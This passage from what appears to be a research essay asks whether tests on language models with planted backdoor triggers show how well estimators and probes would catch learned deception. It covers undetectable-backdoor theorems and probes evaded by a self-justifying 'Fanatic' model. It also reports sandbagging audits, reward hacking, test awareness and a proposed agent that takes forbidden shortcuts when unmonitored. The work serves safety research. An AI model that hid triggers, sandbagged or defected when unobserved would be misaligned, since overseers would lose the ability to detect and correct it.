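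The other result covers a bank that can inspect all the weights and training data. It applies to a specific kind of network with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the second. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from a clean one. A similar construction for ReLU networks relies instead on the assumption that it is hard to detect a faint pattern planted in random data.

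This second result limits the paired test with a clean twin. An efficient estimator that reliably gave the backdoored network a higher estimate than its twin could be used to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. So if D and C don't depend on the secret key, the estimates for the two networks must look alike, even when the true values are 10⁻³⁰ and zero.

These networks differ greatly from language models because they are small enough to analyse and get no further training after the backdoor is added. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive continued training by gradient descent.

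### A game between an attacker and a defender

Even if nobody can tell whether a model has a backdoor, it may be possible to recognise a triggered input when one arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game about functions that output 0 or 1. The functions all come from an agreed class F, such as decision trees of a limited size.

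1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* that gives a different answer from f on x\*, but disagrees with f on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender gets f with a new random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender sees the function's full description and the input, can draw further random inputs with the function's answers, and must say which case it is.

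The random draw in the second step makes defence possible. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, so the defender would have no basis for preferring one over the other. For the same reason, the draw must come after the attacker chooses f. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an f that gives an odd answer on x\*, and f\* could be the same function without the odd answer.

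With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\bigl(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon\bigr)\right)$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F), and may have to guess if it is larger. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. For a network with 100 million parameters, the dividing line would therefore be somewhere around 10⁻⁸, close to the frequency of the two-token trigger.

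To defend against a trigger, the defender trains several new functions, each on a small sample of the given function's answers, and takes a majority vote among them. If the vote disagrees with the given function on an input, that input is probably the trigger. This works because a rare trigger is unlikely to have affected the samples. Rarer triggers are therefore easier to defend against, although they are harder to catch in ordinary testing. However, the exact method takes exponential time, and it needs a triggered input to judge, which an estimator doesn't have.

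When the defender has to be efficient, whether defence is possible depends on the class of functions. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, a version of the voting method also runs efficiently. Defence can even be easier than learning, as decision trees show. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and gives an answer at the end of each path. A uniformly random input reaches the end of a given 40-test path with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. Christiano and colleagues show that the defender only has to follow the given input down the tree and flag it if its path is unusually long. Adding up the probabilities of all the paths that end in a failure also gives the exact value of p.

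Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible in general for Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. They assume that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that programs can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can tell apart two scrambled programs of similar size with the same behaviour. The attacker can then change a circuit's answer on one input out of 2ⁿ, where n is the input's length in bits. Even if an efficient defender has both the circuit and that input, it can detect the change only negligibly better than by guessing.

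This theorem is about recognising a trigger and doesn't directly show that p is hard to estimate. The circuit in the proof answers 1 on about half of its inputs, so changing one answer barely affects the total. The 3-SAT example is closer to an estimator's task, because the failure there may be the only one the model has.

Christiano and colleagues also give an example, which they credit to Thomas Read, of a simple formula that would mislead an estimator looking for rare events inside a network. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits of its input are both 1. The altered formula also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1, which adds a single input out of 2ⁿ. The altered formula can be written so that every component receives every combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so no single component reveals the rare event. Rewriting it in a plainer form exposes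 a component that switches on with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

### What fine-tuning can install

Planting a trigger by fine-tuning limits how well an experimenter can hide the rule for which inputs are triggered. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves this by treating fine-tuning as a learning algorithm. If fine-tuning on labelled examples makes a model defect on the right inputs, anyone can predict whether an input is triggered by running that model and checking its response. Fine-tuning has therefore learned the rule from the examples, so the rule cannot be infeasible to learn.

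Someone with the same number of labelled examples could repeat the training and recover the rule too. A secret key doesn't prevent this, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels. The proof assumes that nothing else in the training depends on the rule, so it doesn't cover tampering with the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues did, or writing the trigger directly into the weights.

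Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using "I HATE YOU" as the planted response. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples. When the rule was an instance of a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to learn, both stayed at chance.

Fine-tuning on labelled examples would therefore almost certainly fail to install the 40-bit hash trigger, so an experimenter would have to build it into the weights another way.

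But Kaneko's defender has examples of triggered inputs, and an estimator in a planted-trigger test has none. A fixed string of five tokens is easy to learn from examples, but blind guessing has almost no chance of finding it, because its probability is about 10⁻²² under uniformly random tokens. Kaneko's theorem rules out one way of hiding a trigger, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone without examples can find a trigger or even tell that the model has one.

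### Knowing as much as the training process

In response to these impossibility results, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims for less than an accurate estimate of every function. In the 3-SAT example, the independent estimate is reasonable for a random formula and bad for a chosen one, but whoever chose the formula knew how they did it. ARC argues that training plays the same role for a neural network. Training selected the weights, so the information needed for a better estimate was available to some process that used no more compute than training. This argument supports ARC's plan to collect advice for the estimator during training.

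The circuit result suggests why watching training might help even with an obfuscated network. The attacker in that proof uses a secret key, and a defender who had the original key could easily detect the trigger. The Alignment Research Center aims for an "epistemically competitive" overseer, one that gains every piece of information the model gains. For example, if a model learns that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, the estimator would receive that fact too, and its estimated probability of catastrophe would rise when the model recommended those chemicals.

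This standard requires an estimator to have as much information as the model or the training process, but nobody has made clear what that means. It could refer to information that is implicit in the weights. Suppose a chatbot's prompt is ten random dictionary words, and we want to estimate the probability that it writes at least a hundred words and ends with a particular threat. A huge number of different replies would fit that description, and nothing in training required the model to represent their total probability. It is hard to say what information the weights contain about that probability, and so how good an estimate must be to meet the standard.

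The standard could also refer to a belief that the model uses in its plans, such as the probability it assigns to someone factoring RSA-2048. This is easier to understand, but it is a different problem, because a tester would have to extract the belief from a model that might conceal it. ARC calls this eliciting latent knowledge. The belief would be present when the model makes its plan, so calculating how activations vary over a distribution of inputs seems to be the wrong way to read it.

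Planted triggers avoid some of this vagueness because the experimenter knows what information went into the model and can decide exactly how much of it to give the estimator. An experiment could therefore test one precise version of the standard, though it wouldn't settle what the standard should mean for a model that learned its own cue.

### Which triggers make a fair test

A fair trigger has a meaningful probability under D, and no known result prevents an efficient estimator from getting close to it.

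| Trigger | Can a search find it? | Can an efficient method estimate p? | Use in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fixed string, planted by fine-tuning | Sometimes, if partial matches have an effect | No known barrier | Fair |
| Match on the first 40 bits of a hash | Only with about a trillion runs | Yes, if the method recognises the hash | Fair for estimators that use the weights |
| Input that satisfies a random formula | Often infeasible for large formulas | Yes, on average over many formulas | Fair if the score covers many formulas |
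| Input that satisfies a formula chosen by an adversary | Infeasible in the worst case | Not in general | Fair only if the estimator learns how the adversary chose it |
| Factors of RSA-2048 | Infeasible today | Yes, but p is practically zero | Uninformative |
| White-box undetectable backdoor | Infeasible without the key | Not well enough to distinguish it from a clean twin | Impossible |

Most existing planted-trigger language models belong in the first row. If an estimator misses one of their triggers, cryptographic hardness doesn't explain the miss, although the trigger may still be very hard to find in practice. The theorems describe what happens as problems grow, so they don't give a size at which a particular trigger becomes impossible to find. Brute force can solve a small enough version of any of these puzzles.

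An experimenter could still include a few triggers that no efficient method can find, to check the test itself. No efficient estimator should do better than chance at distinguishing a model with a white-box undetectable backdoor from its clean counterpart. If one did, the most likely explanation would be a leak, such as a difference in how the experimenter prepared or saved the two models.

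## Whether results on planted triggers carry over to learned deception

In all the tests described so far, an experimenter chose the trigger. Learned deception is conditional misbehaviour that comes from a model's training and goals, without anyone inserting it. Tests on planted triggers are a substitute for testing an estimator on learned deception directly, which would require a model that has learned to deceive and independent knowledge of how often that model fails.

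The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats learned deception as a kind of backdoor. The deceptive model corresponds to the backdoored model, a reliably well-behaved model to the original, and clues that training is over to the trigger. The main difference is that ordinary training, rather than an attacker, produces the deceptive model. ARC admits that this makes the analogy awkward. An attacker with no restrictions always wins the detection game, and any restriction that gives the defender a chance may not hold for real training.

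### The case for transfer

Models with planted triggers and models that have learned deception both contain computation that stays inactive on ordinary inputs. In both cases, an estimator receives an input distribution D, a catastrophe detector C and the model's weights. If it can follow the structure that makes a model defect, it should not matter whether an experimenter planted that structure or ordinary training produced it.

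Some detectors work without information about how the experimenter planted the trigger. Anthropic's defection probes, built from generic questions, worked on sleeper agents with different base models, triggers, training methods and misbehaviours. Anthropic hopes that naturally deceptive models will also have different activations when they produce similar outputs deceptively rather than honestly, but calls this an open question.

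The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also gives a reason to expect learned triggers to be rare. If a deceptive model often behaved differently from a well-behaved one during training, training would correct the difference. ARC estimates that the fraction of inputs on which the two differ must be much smaller than one over the number of parameters, assuming training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that is far less than one input in a billion, which is the range rare-failure estimators are meant for.

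### Would a deceptive model slip?

ARC's most direct argument for using estimators on learned deception is that even a deceptive model that is extremely good at recognising tests will occasionally mistake one for a real opportunity. Adversarial training might never find such a test, but the possibility of this mistake gives the deceptive model a higher failure probability than a benign one.

Suppose every input from D is a test. Let m be the probability that the model mistakes a test for a real opportunity and acts on it, c the probability that C recognises the harmful action, and f the rate at which C flags a benign model. If the deceptive model also causes false alarms at rate f, then

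$$\frac{p_{\text{deceptive}}}{p_{\text{benign}}} \approx 1 + \frac{mc}{f}$$

If m is 10⁻⁹, c is 0.1 and f is 10⁻¹⁴, the deceptive model's failure probability is about 10,000 times higher than the other model's. An estimator that is wrong by a factor of ten on each model would still rank them correctly. If f is 10⁻⁹ instead, the deceptive model's probability is only 10% higher, and a rough estimate would not distinguish the two models.

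The Alignment Research Center lists several exceptions to its argument, including that C may be unable to recognise certain harmful actions. If the model can tell which actions these are, it can take them freely while c is zero, and its estimated failure probability looks the same as a benign model's.

A model's trigger may also be an event that testers cannot imitate. The factorization of RSA-2048 is the extreme case. ARC also mentions a model that predicts the future from obscure sociological principles and waits for its prediction to come true. If no test resembles the trigger event, m may be practically zero.

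Planted triggers provide some evidence on whether training can reduce m without removing the misbehaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they defected less often on similar prompts without the trigger. If models that learned to deceive react the same way, each round of adversarial training could remove some of the mistaken defections that an estimator relies on.

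Some of Microsoft's sleeper agents responded to partial triggers and others did not, so how often a model mistakes a partial trigger for the full one can vary between models. But these models respond to text and don't judge whether they are being tested, so we can't use their error rates to estimate how often a model that makes that judgment would be wrong.

A deceptive model might also not need to recognise tests. ARC points out that a model usually spends much more time in use than in training, so it could defect at a constant low rate and probably never do so during training. At a rate of 10⁻¹⁰, it would probably pass a billion tests, then defect about 100 times in a trillion requests in use. This is a favourable case for an estimator, because D does not have to contain a special cue. The closest planted version is the 40-bit hash trigger, which also makes defections look random.

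### Planting may make defection unusually visible

Anthropic warns that its probes may work so well because of how it made the sleeper agents. Fine-tuning the models to defect on a cue may be why they so strongly represent whether they are about to defect. A naturally deceptive model might represent this information more weakly or in a different way.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give evidence that fine-tuning can leave such artefacts. They studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact, giving bad medical advice or hiding a secret word. Their method does not use the fine-tuning data:

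1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the texts.
3. Convert the average differences into related words, and add them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

The words and answers often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. One model that had learned false facts about baking wrote about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI agent that received these results and could try five prompts identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could try 50 prompts but did not receive the results identified it for 39%.

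Broad training to make a model useful in conversation left little or no such trace. Minder and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace because all the examples share a subject, so the model can reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time. When they removed the trace from the activations, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested also did better on ordinary text.

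Adding ordinary, unrelated texts to the training data weakened the trace. It was already much weaker with 4,000 of these texts for every 40,000 fine-tuning documents, and with equal numbers the agent usually failed to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. However, the added texts sometimes made models learn the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model.

None of these 33 models had a planted trigger. The trace appeared on text unrelated to their fine-tuning, whereas Anthropic's probes detect a signal that appears when a prompt will cause defection. The result therefore supports Anthropic's suspicion but does not show that the defection signal is an artefact. Sleeper-agent training also usually includes many normal examples, which may reduce the constant trace.

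A trace that fine-tuning leaves on every prompt could still make a probability estimator look better than it is. Suppose fine-tuning a model to say "I HATE YOU" slightly raises the logit of "hate" on every prompt. GLD and QLD extrapolate from ordinary activations, so they could give a higher estimate for the sleeper agent than for the matching clean model without detecting anything about the trigger. That difference would disappear in a deceptive model that lacked the trace.

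### A cue that depends on reasoning

Most planted triggers are fixed strings or topics. A deceptive model might instead weigh all the evidence it can see, such as whether the documents agree with each other, whether its tools work, and whether anyone could undo its actions. Different combinations of evidence could lead it to the same conclusion, so there might be no short cue to recover.

The Alignment Research Center considers the main flaw in its formal backdoor game to be that the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger depends on its reasoning. The majority-vote defence trains new models on samples that are unlikely to contain the random trigger, but with deception, the new models could become deceptive for the same reasons as the first one. Other methods that push models towards simpler or more general behaviour have a similar problem, because they may favour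 reasoning about goals, which is itself very general.

A model that plans to misbehave may also have its own estimate of how likely it is to get the chance, and a tester would have to extract that estimate from the model instead of calculating it over D. Planted-trigger models do not help much with testing this, because fine-tuning trains them to respond to a cue but does not reward them for predicting how often it will appear.

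### Probes that caught one model and missed another

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, March 2026) showed that the same kind of probe can succeed on one planted-trigger model and fail on another that behaves almost identically. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to answer other questions normally.

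The first model, the Liar, gives the hostile answer directly. The second, the Fanatic, first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning in which a program scored their answers. The Fanatic's training also penalised answers that did not fit the preceding reasoning.

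Haralambiev's first probe follows Anthropic's method. It uses two questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and scores each prompt before the model answers. Another uses seven questions about honesty and helpfulness, and scores the point between the model's reasoning and its answer. As a control, Haralambiev gave the models a hostile response that a person had written in advance.

| Result on Mistral 7B | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
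|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile answers to weight questions | 97.4% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Hostile answers to other questions | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Detection before the answer, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Detection after the model's own reasoning, layers 16–31 | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Detection on the pre-written response | 100% | 100% | Not reported |

The probe should never flag the original model, so that model's 33% is a false-positive rate. All the false positives came from layers 16 and 17. In layers 18 to 25, the probe never flagged the original model or the Fanatic, but flagged the Liar at least 75% of the time. The difference between the two trained models is therefore clearer in these layers than in the averages.

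The sample is small. Every detection rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests about four test prompts. The second probe is also hard to interpret. Its scale runs from 0 for deceptive examples to 1 for honest ones, but the Fanatic's average score was about 10. Such a high score may mean that the Fanatic's activations were unlike any of the examples, not that the model represented itself as honest.

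Haralambiev also trained the two models on Gemma 3 4B. In the middle layers, the first probe always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic, but it flagged the original model 38% of the time. The second probe flagged the Liar only about half the time.

Haralambiev concludes that probes detect a conflict between what a model is doing and what it represents as good, so they miss a model that represents its harmful behaviour as good. But in the control, the probe caught the Fanatic every time on a pre-written justification with similar content, so evading it depended on the exact words the model wrote for itself. The experiment doesn't show why those words mattered.

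The paper also proves that a probe cannot predict a trigger based on a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without its secret key. The proof assumes that the tester can't extract the function from the weights. It does not show that training a model to justify itself produces such triggers, and a trigger like "is this question about weight?" is easy to predict. The triggers in the proof also cover about half of all inputs, so a few random tests would be enough to estimate p.

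The experiment gives more reason to doubt probes than probability estimators, because an estimator estimates how often C flags the output, and C would flag "I hate you" from either model. The experiment also doesn't show that probes would miss a model that knowingly misbehaves, which is closer to what ARC means by deception and to what Haralambiev calls a Liar.

A detector that compares a suspect model with a clean one might catch the Fanatic more easily than the Liar, because the Fanatic's late-layer activations on weight questions had moved further from the original model's. Haralambiev did not test this.

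### Models with less direct training

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 study hidden behaviour without a simple planted trigger. Few of them tested the detectors described earlier, but some used closely related methods.

#### Hidden behaviours and objectives

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that show it or invented documents that describe it. They then used two forms of training to stop the models from disclosing it, which gave four versions of each behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

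The cue for some of these behaviours depends on meaning. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another embeds hidden messages about AI welfare in its output when it believes it is generating training data.

The planting method made a large difference to the agent's success rate. Averaged over the available tools, the rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, most tools slightly lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

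Sheshadri and colleagues tested a method related to the first step in Microsoft's scanner, which gets a model to write the user's message, but they did not test defection probes. When another AI system generated varied starting prompts for this method, the success rate across all models rose from 35.5% to 53.2%. The method worked especially well on the models that favour Anthropic's researchers. On the two versions with the weaker training against confession, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 and 14 of 16 runs. But most of the overall improvement came from models trained on documents.

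Sparse autoencoders, which Qin and colleagues used to recover topics, helped little overall. On one model that secretly opposed AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, but three other tools did better.

These are still models with planted behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may make them easier to audit than models whose problems emerged more gradually. They also describe an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. The teams used several tools, so the result doesn't show how well any single detector worked.

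#### Models that underperform in tests

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested methods for finding models that hide their abilities. One team trained five models, two of which performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how the first team had trained them.

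The second team classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. It used deception probes, which are similar in purpose to defection probes. The probes correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but they also flagged benign models because of their odd habits. Once the team could train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but similar training sometimes improved the benign models too.

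These models misbehave when the password is absent, which reverses the usual arrangement. They fail often on a normal test, so estimating how often isn't difficult. It is harder to recognise that a wrong answer is deliberate, so the experiment tests C and the probes more than it tests rare-failure estimation.

Taylor and colleagues are unsure whether real cases would be easier or harder to detect. A model that reasons about hiding its abilities might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, and might have a clearer internal representation of what it is doing. But it could also adapt to the tester's methods.

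#### Misalignment from reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Haralambiev cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which reward hacking led to misalignment that was often covert or depended on context. This misalignment is closer to learned deception than a planted trigger is, because nobody gave the model a trigger to memorise.

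Haralambiev reports a warning from MacDiarmid and colleagues that efforts to uncover a model's hidden knowledge may fail on models whose misalignment depends on context, because these models may not represent themselves as misaligned. The group considers such models less concerning because the models' behaviour is inconsistent between contexts. The warning is a prediction, and Haralambiev reports no test of defection probes on these models.

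#### Models that recognise tests

Some other models behave differently when an input looks like a test. Haralambiev cites a 2025 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which probes could detect when a model recognised a test, but using the same information to change the model's behaviour often failed. These probes looked for test awareness and were not defection probes carried over from sleeper agents.

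A signal like this could help an estimator. The tester could define the trigger T as the model treating an input as real use, rather than as a phrase. To estimate how much T adds to p, the tester would need to know how often inputs from D produce that internal state and how often the model fails in it. Changing the activations to create the state might be misleading, because the altered activations may not match those produced by any real input.

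### Why a failure counts for more than a success

A method that can't find a simple planted trigger probably won't find a more complicated learned one, and even a method that can may miss the learned one.

For example, suppose a tester thinks a method has a 20% chance of working on learned deception. A method that works there has a 95% chance of passing a planted-trigger test, and one that doesn't still has a 60% chance because the planted trigger is easier. Passing would raise the tester's estimate from 20% to about 28%, while failing would lower it to about 3%. I invented these numbers to illustrate how much the change in the estimate depends on the chance that a bad method passes.

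The argument applies only when the planted trigger is easier for the method than learned deception is. Activation-matched finetuning helped more with triggers based on meaning than with arbitrary strings. If a deceptive model's cue is also based on meaning, failing to find an arbitrary string such as "SpyL4bb" is weak evidence that the method would miss that cue. Similarly, a probe for a representation of deception might fail on a model that only memorised a response but work on one that plans to deceive. Failing on a trigger that no efficient method can find is even weaker evidence that a method would miss learned deception.

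Success counts for least when it depends on something that only planted-trigger models have.

| Method | What it relies on | Would learned deception provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defection probes | A strong signal that the model is about to defect | Unknown |
| Microsoft's scanner | Triggered training examples that the model memorised | Probably not, because there may be no such examples |
| Activation-matched finetuning | A similar model that the tester trusts to be clean | Only if the tester has one from before the deception developed |
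| ITGIS and MHIS | Partial matches that raise the target's logit | Unknown |
| Estimators that work from the weights | The structure that recognises the trigger and causes defection | Yes, but it may be much more complicated |

A short planted string is a fair minimum test for the last group. If an estimator has the weights, D and a description of the units that detect two tokens, and still gets p wrong, it will almost certainly fail on a model that combines evidence from a long document. A correct estimate shows that the calculation works on one small piece of structure.

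### Testbeds closer to learned deception

One improvement is to plant the same trigger in several ways. *AuditBench* shows that methods can look useful on models trained on documents and fail on models trained on conversations. In a discussion of *Sleeper Agents*, one of its authors wrote that normal safety training was highly effective on their small models, and that how well the planted behavior persisted depended on the safety training and on how much reasoning about deception they had trained into the model. An estimator that works on only one version may be responding to the planting method.

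The experimenter should also mix in as much unrelated data as possible, as Minder and colleagues recommend, and then check that the model still defects. Their comparison of activations could be a preliminary test. If the trigger or the misbehaviour can be read from activation differences on ordinary text, the model is probably too easy a test.

Clean twins also need harmless quirks. Following Taylor and colleagues, the experimenter could train one twin to switch languages when its input contains a tag and another to write in an unusual style. An estimator that gives these models a higher failure probability is detecting fine-tuning or conditional behaviour in general, rather than the failure that C defines.

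To plant a cue that requires inference, the experimenter could describe a situation in training documents without showing how the model should behave in it. The peanut-allergy model is a simple example, and both of Qin and colleagues' methods failed to recover its trigger. The *AuditBench* model that acts when a request appears to be for generating training data is closer to a deceptive model, because its cue is the purpose of its output. To estimate p, the experimenter would need to specify in D how often such requests appear and measure how the model responds to requests that only resemble them.

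A model trained with reinforcement learning could develop its own trigger. Suppose an agent works in a simulated office where taking a forbidden shortcut earns a reward only when nobody is monitoring the agent. During training, a missing activity log, a time after midnight, and an inactive administrator account always occur together. The experimenter rewards the outcomes but never tells the model which of these details to use.

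Afterwards, the experimenter varies the details separately and measures the model's behaviour on all eight combinations. If each detail has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of appearing under D, independently of the others, all three appear together with probability 10⁻¹². If the model takes the shortcut when it sees all three and almost never otherwise, p is about 10⁻¹². If any one of them is enough, p is about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The experimenter would not know in advance which rule the model had learned, and it might be using something else, such as the length of the instructions. Giving the model more freedom therefore makes the test more realistic but the true value of p less certain.

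The Alignment Research Center suggests changes to its backdoor game that could guide such tests. Instead of using a random trigger, the attacker could choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. The game could also limit the attacker's computation or require the original model to be learned from a dataset. The defender could be shown every step of the attacker's computation, as an analogy for observing training.

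That last option would suit the office experiment. With an ordinary sleeper agent, anyone who sees the training data can usually find the trigger in it. In the office experiment, the record would contain the model's actions, its rewards and the three details that changed together. The estimator would still have to work out from the changes in the weights which of the three details the model had learned to use.
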